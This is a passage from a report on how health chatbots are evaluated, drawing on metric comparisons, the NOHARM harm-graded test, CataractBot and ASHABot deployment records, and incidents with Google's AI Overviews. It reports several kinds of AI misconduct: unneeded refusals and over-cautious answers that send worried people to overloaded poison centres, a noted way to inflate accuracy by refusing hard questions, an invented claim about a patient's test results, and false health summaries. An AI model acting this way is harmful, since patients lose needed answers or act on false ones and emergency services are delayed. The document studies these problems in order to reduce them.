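All four automatic scores rose when the model first received the guideline, but then barely followed the specialists' marks. After the tables were rewritten, accuracy rose from 78% to 90%, while the three word-based scores fell and embedding similarity did not change. A team relying on these scores would have concluded that rewriting the tables had not helped.

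Suppose, for example, that the expert's answer is "Take one dose within 48 hours of the ill person's first symptoms". Changing "48" to "84" keeps 11 of the 12 words but gives a dangerous deadline. "You have two days from when your flatmate fell ill to take it, once only" is correct but shares only "ill" and "take" with the expert's answer. Embeddings handle paraphrases better, but two sentences that differ in one number can still have almost the same embedding.

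Ceresa and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre compared expert marks from 0 to 5 with BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings. They plotted the average BERTScore for each mark, which can reveal a general trend but not whether the score would pick out an individual bad answer. The centre's best system averaged a BERTScore of 0.83 on a standard set of research questions. On a separate set of 15 questions about digital models of patients, experts gave six of its answers 3 or less. These results do not directly test BERTScore because the questions differed, but they show that a system with a high average can still give many poor answers.

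Similarity scores may still detect large differences, such as those between answers written with and without a guideline. In *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization*, both the similarity scores and clinicians' ratings favoured answers written with retrieval. The scores are much weaker evidence for smaller choices, such as which splitting method to use in the hepatitis C follow-up.

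### What a safety score needs

Average accuracy gives wrong opening hours and a wrong dose the same weight. A safety score therefore needs to record how much harm each mistake could cause.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which studied real conversations in four countries of the Global South, rated the likelihood and severity of harm on separate scales from 1 to 7. Separate scales suit mistakes such as leaving out the pregnancy exception for Carrow fever. This omission is unlikely to harm any given reader, because most are not pregnant, but it could severely harm those who are, and a single "mostly correct" mark would hide that difference.

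The likelihood scale lists recommending a professional as an example of advice with essentially no risk. An unneeded refusal may still be risky because it can delay urgent treatment, so refusals need a harm rating too.

A safety score should also count refusals separately from wrong answers, which the Joint Research Centre did not do in its marking. In the German study, the "wrong" category included answers that failed to address the question as well as dangerous recommendations, so some of the 11% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers marked wrong may have been harmless.

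Omitted warnings need a separate check because a faithfulness score cannot detect them. Before seeing any answers, reviewers can list the warnings each one must contain. They can then mark an answer as missing a required warning even if the rest of it is excellent.

The test also needs questions from outside the corpus, including some that sound as if they belong to it. The correct behaviour depends on the service as well as the wording of the question. He and colleagues give the example of a patient who asks whether stomach cramps and vomiting are normal. An assistant for bowel surgery patients must respond, but one for eye surgery patients should not try to answer from its documents.

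Repeated runs are necessary because a model can give different answers to the same question. If a dangerous answer appears in 10% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is 10% with one run, 41% with five, and 88% with 20. Repetition is most useful for questions where a mistake could cause serious harm. A wide range of questions is still needed, because running one question 20 times provides no information about the others.

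These practices are still uncommon. Zhao and colleagues found a formal safety evaluation in 45 of the 157 studies (29%). About half of those evaluations were mainly general ratings of safety, harm or clinical risk.

Automatic measures might help find the answers that most need expert attention. A study by He and colleagues used faithfulness, context relevance, refusal accuracy and whether the question was in scope to predict which answers two eye surgeons would consider harmful. The predictions had an average F1 score of about 0.84 (1 is perfect). But the test set contained only about 23 answers, and clinicians had written some of the harmful ones because the models produced too few. Harmful answers that models produce may be harder to recognise. The measures also almost never identified answers that the surgeons considered slightly inappropriate.

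### A test that grades harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed harm-graded test that includes medical retrieval systems. The updated version covers models available in mid-2026. It uses 100 cases based on written requests for advice that doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. The main analysis compares 20 general and medical language models with four retrieval tools made for clinicians.

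The team listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means leaving the action out could cause harm, and a rating of 3 or less means recommending it could cause harm. Errors are more severe the further the rating is from the middle of the scale, so failing to recommend an action rated 9 is a severe error. An error counted as severe only if the ratings from all three doctors made it severe.

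The overall score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose the Carrow fever answer needs two points of moderate importance (take one dose, and take it within 48 hours) and one of severe importance (the exception for pregnancy). An answer that omits the exception contains two of the three points, so its unweighted completeness is 67%. Its weighted score is (8 + 8) / (8 + 8 + 24), or 40%.

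Wu and colleagues chose the weights because they produced stable rankings of the models, so the weights don't measure how much worse one harm is than another. An agency could keep the method and set its own weights, as it would when applying the cost rule to refusals.

Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The four retrieval tools had the lowest rates, with no significant differences among them. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a score that checked only whether the recommendations a system made were correct would have missed most of them.

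The comparison does not prove that retrieval made the tools safer, because they also have their own instructions and other features that the general models lack. Asking for a complete answer in the prompt improved the general models' scores but lowered the retrieval tools' scores, perhaps because the tools already had carefully written instructions.

The team also calculated that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the systems. This supports counting the harm of refusals, but the figure should not be applied to a public chatbot. In these cases a doctor had already decided to ask a specialist for help, so doing nothing was unusually risky.

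To test consistency, doctors selected ten changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra detail in the patient's history. Every system did worse on the changed cases, but the retrieval tools declined less than the general models. The published graph shows each system's worst score as the number of versions grows. That score can only stay the same or fall, so random variation in the answers could lower it even if the changes had no effect. Running the unchanged case the same number of times would show how much of the decline came from the changes.

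A model judge graded the answers, and it agreed with doctors more closely than the UKHSA judge did on factual consistency. Its average kappa with three doctors was 0.80, compared with 0.78 among the doctors. This version of kappa gives partial credit for near matches, and the judge used newer models, so the figures are not directly comparable with the UKHSA results. The task was also easier, because the doctors had already decided which actions were safe and the judge only had to check whether an answer included each one.

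A health agency could divide the work in the same way, with experts listing the required points, warnings and dangerous errors for each test question, and a judge checking answers for them one at a time. There is less room for disagreement over whether an answer tells pregnant readers not to take the antibiotic than over whether it is factually consistent.

However, the judge in this test was strict and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which some models may not have treated as part of the question. The harm rates therefore depend on how complete the doctors expected an answer to be, and are not estimates of how many patients would be hurt.

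## Records from health chatbots in use

Most of the tests described so far used questions that researchers chose in advance. People using a chatbot in daily life ask what they need to know in their own words. The chatbot's records show how often it refuses to answer and sometimes what people do next.

Two projects in India have published detailed records from health chatbots in use, one for patients at an eye hospital and the other for community health workers. Both chatbots used GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken, and searched documents that health professionals had selected.

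### CataractBot in a Bangalore eye hospital

CataractBot answers questions about cataract surgery over WhatsApp at Sankara Eye Hospital. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) analysed 24 weeks of its records in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*. In those weeks, 318 patients and attendants (relatives or friends looking after the patients) sent 1,992 messages, of which 195 were greetings and other small talk and 1,797 were questions.

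The chatbot answers only from the hospital's corpus and otherwise replies that it does not know. Its reply arrives in about nine seconds, with a label marking it as unverified. A doctor then checks replies to medical questions, and a patient coordinator checks replies to logistical ones, such as questions about appointments and insurance. They mark whether each reply is "accurate and complete" and, if it isn't, write a correction. The chatbot merges the correction with its first reply and sends the patient the new version. These checks took 2 hours and 40 minutes on average, so a patient could easily act on the first reply before the correction came.

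| | Medical questions | Logistical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number asked | 1,268 | 529 |
| Refused | 9.30% | 23.25% |
| Accurate and complete, among replies that experts checked | 84.52% | 69.46% |
| Left without a check or a needed correction | 1.26% | 25.14% |

Gaps in the documents caused 37.50% of the refusals. For example, the documents listed no light yoga postures that are safe after surgery. Another 29.38% were replies to questions about one patient, such as what blood sugar level that person should maintain before the operation. The chatbot could not answer these without medical records. Both kinds of refusal are warranted by the definition in the first section. Together they make up about two-thirds of the refusals, and neither a better search nor a better model would have prevented them.

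That share may be somewhat too high. A researcher sorted the messages by reading the questions, the replies and the experts' corrections, but did not search the corpus for each answer. Some answers that seemed to be missing from the corpus may have been in passages that the chatbot failed to retrieve.

The chatbot refused many logistical questions because it had no access to the surgery schedule. The hospital was supposed to phone attendants the day before surgery to confirm the time. That day accounted for 38% of all logistical questions, and many people wanted to know when to arrive. One attendant asked when to come to the hospital and then tapped nine of the chatbot's suggested questions, including one about the inpatient department's phone number. A refusal rate counts messages, so one person with one unmet need can account for several refusals. Sachdeva and colleagues propose connecting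 the chatbot to the hospital's patient records, which would raise privacy problems that a chatbot that answers from public leaflets does not have.

Unclear or incomplete questions caused a further 22.43% of the refusals. The experts often responded by asking for the missing detail, such as the patient's identification number. But the chatbot could not carry on a conversation over several turns, so when patients sent the number, it replied again that it did not know.

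The researchers found only five replies (0.25% of messages) that the model had invented. In one case, a patient typed only "Reports?" and the chatbot replied that the surgical team already had the patient's test results and would take all necessary precautions. The chatbot had no way of knowing this, and a patient who believed the reply might not have brought the results to the hospital.

The chatbot looks far better when judged by how often it invented information than by the experts' marks. The experts marked 319 replies as not accurate and complete, and 145 of these were refusals. The other 174 were answers, about 11% of the 1,556 questions it answered. Most of these answers were probably incomplete rather than false, because about three-quarters of the experts' corrections added information. Only 7.80% of the corrections to medical replies were factual, and many of those reflected one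 doctor's preference. For example, the chatbot advised a patient to continue a normal diet after surgery, and a doctor changed this to avoiding oily food, because it can cause coughing that strains the eyes.

### Adding the doctors' corrections to the corpus

The experts corrected 301 replies, or 18% of those they checked. A senior cataract surgeon then decided which of the experts' answers to add to the corpus. The surgeon accepted 205 of the 290 answers reviewed and edited about half of those, usually to add information.

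Over the 24 weeks, the share of replies marked accurate and complete rose from 65.60% in the first four weeks to 84.62% in the last four. Refusals fell by 7.84%. If that figure is in percentage points, fewer refusals can account for at most 8 of the 19-point rise, and the rest must come from fuller or more accurate answers.

The added corrections are a likely cause of the improvement, but the study had no comparison group. The questions may have become easier, or the experts may have become more lenient as they tired of checking similar replies. Running the last month's questions against the original corpus would have taken little work and distinguished between these explanations.

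Experts' corrections also introduced new faults. One doctor approved the advice to wait ten days after surgery before washing one's hair, and another changed the wait to two weeks. The surgeon added the second answer to the corpus without removing the first. The chatbot then gave the wait as ten days, two weeks or "10-14 days", and each doctor kept correcting it to their own preference. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest giving each doctor a separate part of the corpus. This suits a hospital, where patients should follow their own surgeon's advice, but a public health agency needs to settle on one answer before publishing it.

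An editor can also remove a condition that matters. Asked about activities during recovery, one doctor wrote that the patient could read if comfortable with existing glasses, or could ask about temporary ones at the next check-up. The surgeon shortened this to say the patient could resume reading. This mistake has the same effect as a cleaning rule that deletes a footnote.

Corrected answers to questions about one patient could not be added to the corpus, since they would be wrong for everyone else. Answering such questions did not reduce the experts' future work, and the experts often ignored them.

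### ASHABot's pilot test

India has nearly a million Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs, volunteer health workers who visit pregnant women, new mothers and babies in their villages. Their initial training lasts three or four weeks. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2025) describe a WhatsApp chatbot they built for these workers with Khushi Baby, a charity in Rajasthan.

The first corpus was the government's seven-part training module. Khushi Baby collected 197 questions that ASHAs often ask, and the chatbot could not answer 76 of them (39%), mostly because the module did not cover the subject. The team added documents on the missing subjects and repeated the process twice. Testing a chatbot on a list of common questions is an easy way to find gaps in its documents before anyone depends on it.

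Khushi Baby's field staff then tried the chatbot in a pilot between March and May 2024. They asked 374 questions and judged the replies themselves.

| Result | Number | Share of all 374 questions | Share of the 299 answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 273 | 73.0% | 91.3% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 17 | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| Inaccurate | 9 | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Refused | 75 | 20.1% | |

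The pilot chatbot answered 299 of 374 questions, a coverage of 79.9%. Its accuracy was 73.0% if refusals count as failures and 91.3% if they are excluded, so a report could truthfully give either figure. Neither is enough alone, because a chatbot could raise the second figure by refusing all but its easiest questions.

Under the rule in the section on missing evidence, whether the chatbot should have answered depends on how harmful an inaccurate answer is compared with a refusal. Suppose a refusal does one unit of harm and an inaccurate answer does ten. With 3.0% of answers inaccurate, an answer does 0.3 units of harm on average, so the chatbot was right to answer. Refusing is better when an inaccurate answer is more than about 33 times as harmful as a refusal (299/9). If a wrong dose is a hundred times as harmful, an answer with the average error rate does 3 units of harm on average, and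 the chatbot should have refused.

If incomplete answers are as harmful as inaccurate ones, the error rate rises to 26 out of 299, or 8.7%, and the break-even ratio falls to 11.5. An answer that omits a minor detail should count for less than an inaccurate one, but an answer that omits a warning about pregnancy may be as dangerous as a false statement.

The 3.0% error rate is also uncertain. Nine errors in 299 answers give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 5.6%, which puts the tipping point between about 18 and 63. The field staff who judged the answers knew the ASHAs' work well but were not doctors. Two doctors rated separate samples of the replies, and their average accuracy scores were 94% and 85%. These averages can't be converted directly into a share of wrong answers, but the lower one suggests the field staff may have missed some errors.

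At least three of the nine inaccurate answers came from official documents that contradicted each other, for example by giving different doses. As with the outdated diabetes guidance, checking an answer against its source would not have revealed the problem. The team added doctor-verified answers and told the model to prioritize recent updates. This fix works only if the search returns the verified answer along with the older documents. Removing or correcting the wrong dose in the documents would be safer, but a charity may not have the authority to edit the government's text.

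### Refusals caused by translation and speech

Ramjee and colleagues attribute most of the 75 pilot refusals to errors in translating questions or transcribing speech. The system translated each Hindi question into English before searching. In one case it translated "ASHA", the name of the health workers, as "hope", the word's meaning in Hindi. The search was then unlikely to find a passage about the duties of an ASHA.

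The team tested the chatbot with three versions of the input. It refused 35 questions when given the English translation, 32 when given the original Hindi, and 32 when given both. The difference of three questions could easily be chance, and it suggests that translation alone caused few of these refusals. But using the original Hindi cannot correct a word that the speech software misheard, because the transcript already contains the mistake.

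Giving the model both versions helped in at least one later conversation. A health worker asked aloud about a newborn who was breathing slowly, and the software transcribed the Hindi word for "breath" as the word for "mother-in-law". The chatbot replied that there might be a translation error and answered the question about breathing.

Other errors affected the names of treatments. The software transcribed "Antara", a contraceptive injection, as "Anna", and the tuberculosis vaccine BCG as "BCC". For such cases the team built a dictionary of common mishearings, which started with four pairs of words. An agency could compile a similar list from its own refusals. In the laboratory tests described earlier, Kumar and colleagues also found that most transcription errors affected medical words.

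CataractBot refused 26.74% of spoken questions and 18.64% of questions in Indian languages, compared with about 13% of all questions. The paper attributes these refusals to the speech and translation software, but CataractBot would have refused some of these questions in typed English too, because the corpus did not contain the answers. The difference from the overall rate is therefore a better estimate of the software's effect than the full refusal rate. Users sent only 94 voice messages, so the figure for speech is based on about two dozen refusals.

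ASHABot's field records show a similar pattern. Voice messages made up 26.7% of what the health workers sent but 38.3% of the questions the chatbot refused, so it refused spoken questions about 1.7 times as often as the rest. Part of this gap may come from the fact that most of the other messages were taps on follow-up questions the chatbot had suggested, which have no spelling mistakes and may be easier to answer.

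These suggested questions also make the chatbot's overall refusal rate lower than its rate for questions in the workers' own words. In the field, ASHABot refused 264 of 1,612 clinical questions, or 16.4%. Workers tapped 1,040 suggested questions and spoke or typed 721 messages. At the extreme, if the chatbot had answered every suggested question, all 264 refusals would have been among those 721 messages, a rate of 37%. An agency should therefore report refusals separately for suggested questions and for questions people phrase themselves.

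### What health workers did after a refusal

Twenty ASHAs used the chatbot for 107 days between May and August 2024. When it refused to answer a question, it forwarded the question to several of 15 auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise ASHAs and have 18 months of training. If at least three of them agreed, the chatbot sent their shared answer to the ASHA.

This arrangement rarely worked. The nurse-midwives received 6,915 requests to answer a question and accepted 1,491 of them. They reached a shared answer to 19 questions, so 92.8% of the questions the chatbot refused never received one. The 19 answers took about 59 hours on average, and by then the workers had usually found the information elsewhere.

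In interviews, the nurse-midwives said they had no incentive to add to their workload by answering, and some feared that a wrong answer, or admitting they did not know, would count against them. Some questions also lacked a necessary detail, such as whether a medicine was for a mother or a newborn, and the system did not let the supervisor ask. At the eye hospital, by contrast, the experts checked more than 99% of the medical replies. Each question went to the doctor who was to operate on that patient, with a second doctor as backup after three hours. Clear responsibility for each patient may explain much of the difference.

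The health workers responded to a refusal according to how urgent the question was. For important questions, they turned to their handbooks, the internet, a supervisor or a doctor. One worker had accidentally given infants too much iron syrup, because it is hard to measure drops while a baby is moving its hands. The chatbot could not answer, so she asked a more senior health officer, who reassured her that an extra drop or two would do no harm.

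When workers knew part of the answer, they relied on what they knew. One asked three times for a list of hospitals that offer free treatment under a government scheme, never received it, and sent her patients to the two hospitals she already knew. If a question came from curiosity, such as how much exercise is suitable in pregnancy, workers usually dropped it.

The refusal to answer the question about iron syrup meant an extra phone call or conversation, while the refusal on exercise apparently had no effect. Without the list of hospitals, some patients may have travelled farther, but neither the worker nor the researchers could tell from the conversation.

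### How refusals affected trust

Refusals also increased the workers' trust in the chatbot. Several appreciated that it either gave them information or replied that it had no answer. Many had begun by asking questions whose answers they already knew, and they checked the replies less and less often as these proved correct. When a supervisor's answer differed from the chatbot's, the workers were inclined to believe the chatbot, partly because its welcome message mentioned the state's health ministry.

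This trust is reasonable when the chatbot detects that it lacks evidence, but a contradictory dose in an official document does not trigger a refusal. A worker who has learned that the chatbot declines to answer when it lacks evidence may be less likely to check the few answers that are wrong. During training, Ramjee and colleagues warned the workers about possible errors, but they still found that some relied on the chatbot too much.

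The workers did not always trust the chatbot. One rejected its advice to take iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach because she was sure they should be taken at night after food. Her supervisor agreed with her, but the researchers considered the chatbot correct.

Refusals of spoken questions had a different effect, because the chatbot included its transcript of the question. Workers could see what had gone wrong and rephrase the question. They could also see how often the software transcribed them wrongly, and a few stopped asking important questions aloud. One preferred to ask her supervisor which vaccine to use, because she feared that a transcription error would lead her to give the wrong one. Her caution was sensible, and she was probably safer than she would have been if the chatbot had hidden its transcripts.

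The interviews probably overstate how much users valued the chatbot, since the team interviewed only workers who had asked at least ten questions. The field results also include no graded sample of answers like the one from the pilot. Workers called the answer helpful in 95.7% of responses to a short poll that accompanied a fifth of the answers, but a worker who needs to ask about a dose can rarely tell when the answer is wrong.

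### Health answers in Google's AI Overviews

Both Indian chatbots searched documents that professionals had selected, whereas Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, draw on the open web. *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026), a January investigation by the British newspaper The Guardian, found that several of these summaries were false or misleading.

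One of Google's AI health summaries told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists called this the opposite of standard advice and warned that it could increase patients' risk of dying, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Another summary listed the Pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. The cancer charity Eve Appeal repeated the same search and got different summaries based on different sources, according to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026). People may therefore be unable to confirm an answer by searching again.

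The summaries about liver blood tests gave "normal" ranges without accounting for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Someone with serious liver disease could compare a result with the wrong range, conclude that it was normal and miss a follow-up appointment. Expert reviewers found a similar error in the medical retrieval system described in the previous section, where GPT-4o applied a hormone limit that did not fit the patient. A curated corpus reduces the risk of unreliable sources, but a system can still use a number without regard to the group it applies to.

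Google replied that the vast majority of its AI Overviews were factual and that many of the Guardian's examples were "incomplete screenshots". It also said the summaries were about as accurate as its featured snippets, the web page excerpts it has long shown above search results. The Guardian's examples cannot settle whether the vast majority of Overviews are factual, because individual cases do not give an error rate.

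Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports an analysis, not limited to health, in which one in nine claims lacked support in the cited source, though an unsupported claim may still be true. In the retrieval system for NICE guidelines, described in the section on benchmarks, fewer than one claim in a hundred lacked support. The two figures come from different questions and checking methods, so they show only roughly how much a curated corpus might help.

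Google then removed some of the health summaries, Gregory (2026) reported in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*. The changes affected two searches about the normal range for liver tests. Storyboard18, a trade news site, reported that the Guardian could still trigger summaries with variations such as "lft reference range" ("lft" means liver function test). Several hours after the Guardian's report, none of the variations tried produced a summary, but Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. According to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*, Google does not comment on individual removals but confirmed that it acts when summaries lack context.

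Blocking a search phrase fixes less than correcting a document. People can ask about liver tests in hundreds of ways, and each wording needs its own block unless the filter recognises the subject. When an agency adds the missing age and sex to a page in its corpus, the correction can reach everyone whose question retrieves that page. Google mostly can't make such corrections because it does not control the web pages that its summaries use.

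The products also differ in how clearly they warn that an answer may be wrong. CataractBot labelled each reply as unverified until an expert had checked it. Google has said AI Overviews will inform people when it is important to seek expert advice, but Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, found that the company did not make these warnings prominent enough.

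### What conversation records leave out

A chatbot's records show whether a reply was right only if someone checked it. ASHABot forwarded its refusals to supervisors but sent its answers straight to the workers, so a confident wrong answer looked the same in the records as a correct one. At the eye hospital, experts never checked 131 of CataractBot's replies, nearly all of them to logistical questions. To protect privacy, CataractBot also kept no recordings of spoken questions, so nobody could later compare a transcript with what the patient had said.

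The records contain even less about people who give up. The hospital registered 550 people for CataractBot, and 232 of them (42%) never sent a message. Some may have had no questions, while others may have had a wrong phone number on file or not understood how to use the chatbot. When someone stops writing after a refusal, the records also do not show whether they phoned the hospital or went without an answer.

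Some questions never reach the records. One ASHA typed a question about menstruation and deleted it because she thought the man who had introduced her to the chatbot was writing the replies. Another avoided asking about domestic violence for fear that someone could trace the question to her. The researchers learned of both cases only through interviews. An agency that found no questions on these subjects in its records might wrongly conclude that its users did not need guidance on them.

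The records also end before anyone acts on the advice. One health worker had mistakenly given two babies each other's vaccines. She asked ASHABot, which replied that the babies could receive the missed vaccines the following month, and she was relieved. Another health worker spoke with two women who feared that the contraceptive injection caused permanent infertility. She showed them a reply about the injection, and both had it the next morning. The babies and the women did not use ASHABot themselves, so any harm to them would not have appeared in its records.

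Following up every user in a small group could still miss serious harm. If the eye hospital had contacted all 318 users and found no harm, the true rate of harm could still have been almost 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a service with a million users would harm thousands of people.

The public has even less information about commercial products. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when a chatbot or search summary causes harm, no record exists outside the company's platform, users have no way to report it, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. In November 2026 the charity Liver UK (2026) joined Macmillan, Cancer Research UK and others in an open letter asking the British government for safety standards for AI-generated health information and for monitoring of its effects on patient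 safety and health inequalities.

Cautious advice can also cause harm outside the records. Noovo Info's *«Manger du moisi, c'est grave?»* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, reports that calls to French poison centres have surged since Google introduced AI Overviews in the country on 23 July 2026. Callers ask whether they can eat a yogurt that expired a day ago or a salad that had a slug in it. The head of the Paris centre estimates that people mention consulting Google, ChatGPT or a similar tool in at least half of the calls. Some apologise for calling about something that seems harmless, but explain that the AI's answer frightened them and included the number to call.

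In July and August, calls rose by 22% in Toulouse, 33% in Lyon, 51% in Bordeaux and 78% in Marseille, and the increase in Marseille has since reached 140%. The timing and the callers' accounts suggest that AI answers are a major cause, although the figures do not separate the effect of Google's summaries from that of other chatbots or the usual summer accidents. The Marseille centre has a single phone line, which emergency doctors also use when a patient in a coma needs an antidote. A referral that takes a worried caller a few minutes could therefore delay treatment for someone else.

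The cost rule should include this burden on other patients when it is applied to a refusal or a referral. The burden is small when a chatbot sends a few people to a helpline with staff to spare, but it grows quickly once the line is full. An agency that makes its chatbot more cautious would need to monitor the helpline's waiting times as well as the chatbot's records.

The French centres are considering a recorded message that would ask callers without symptoms to ring back during office hours. They have also asked Google and several chatbot companies to improve their tools' answers, but have not yet had a reply. Their Belgian counterparts have changed their website in response to the same problem, but it is too early to know whether this has reduced calls.
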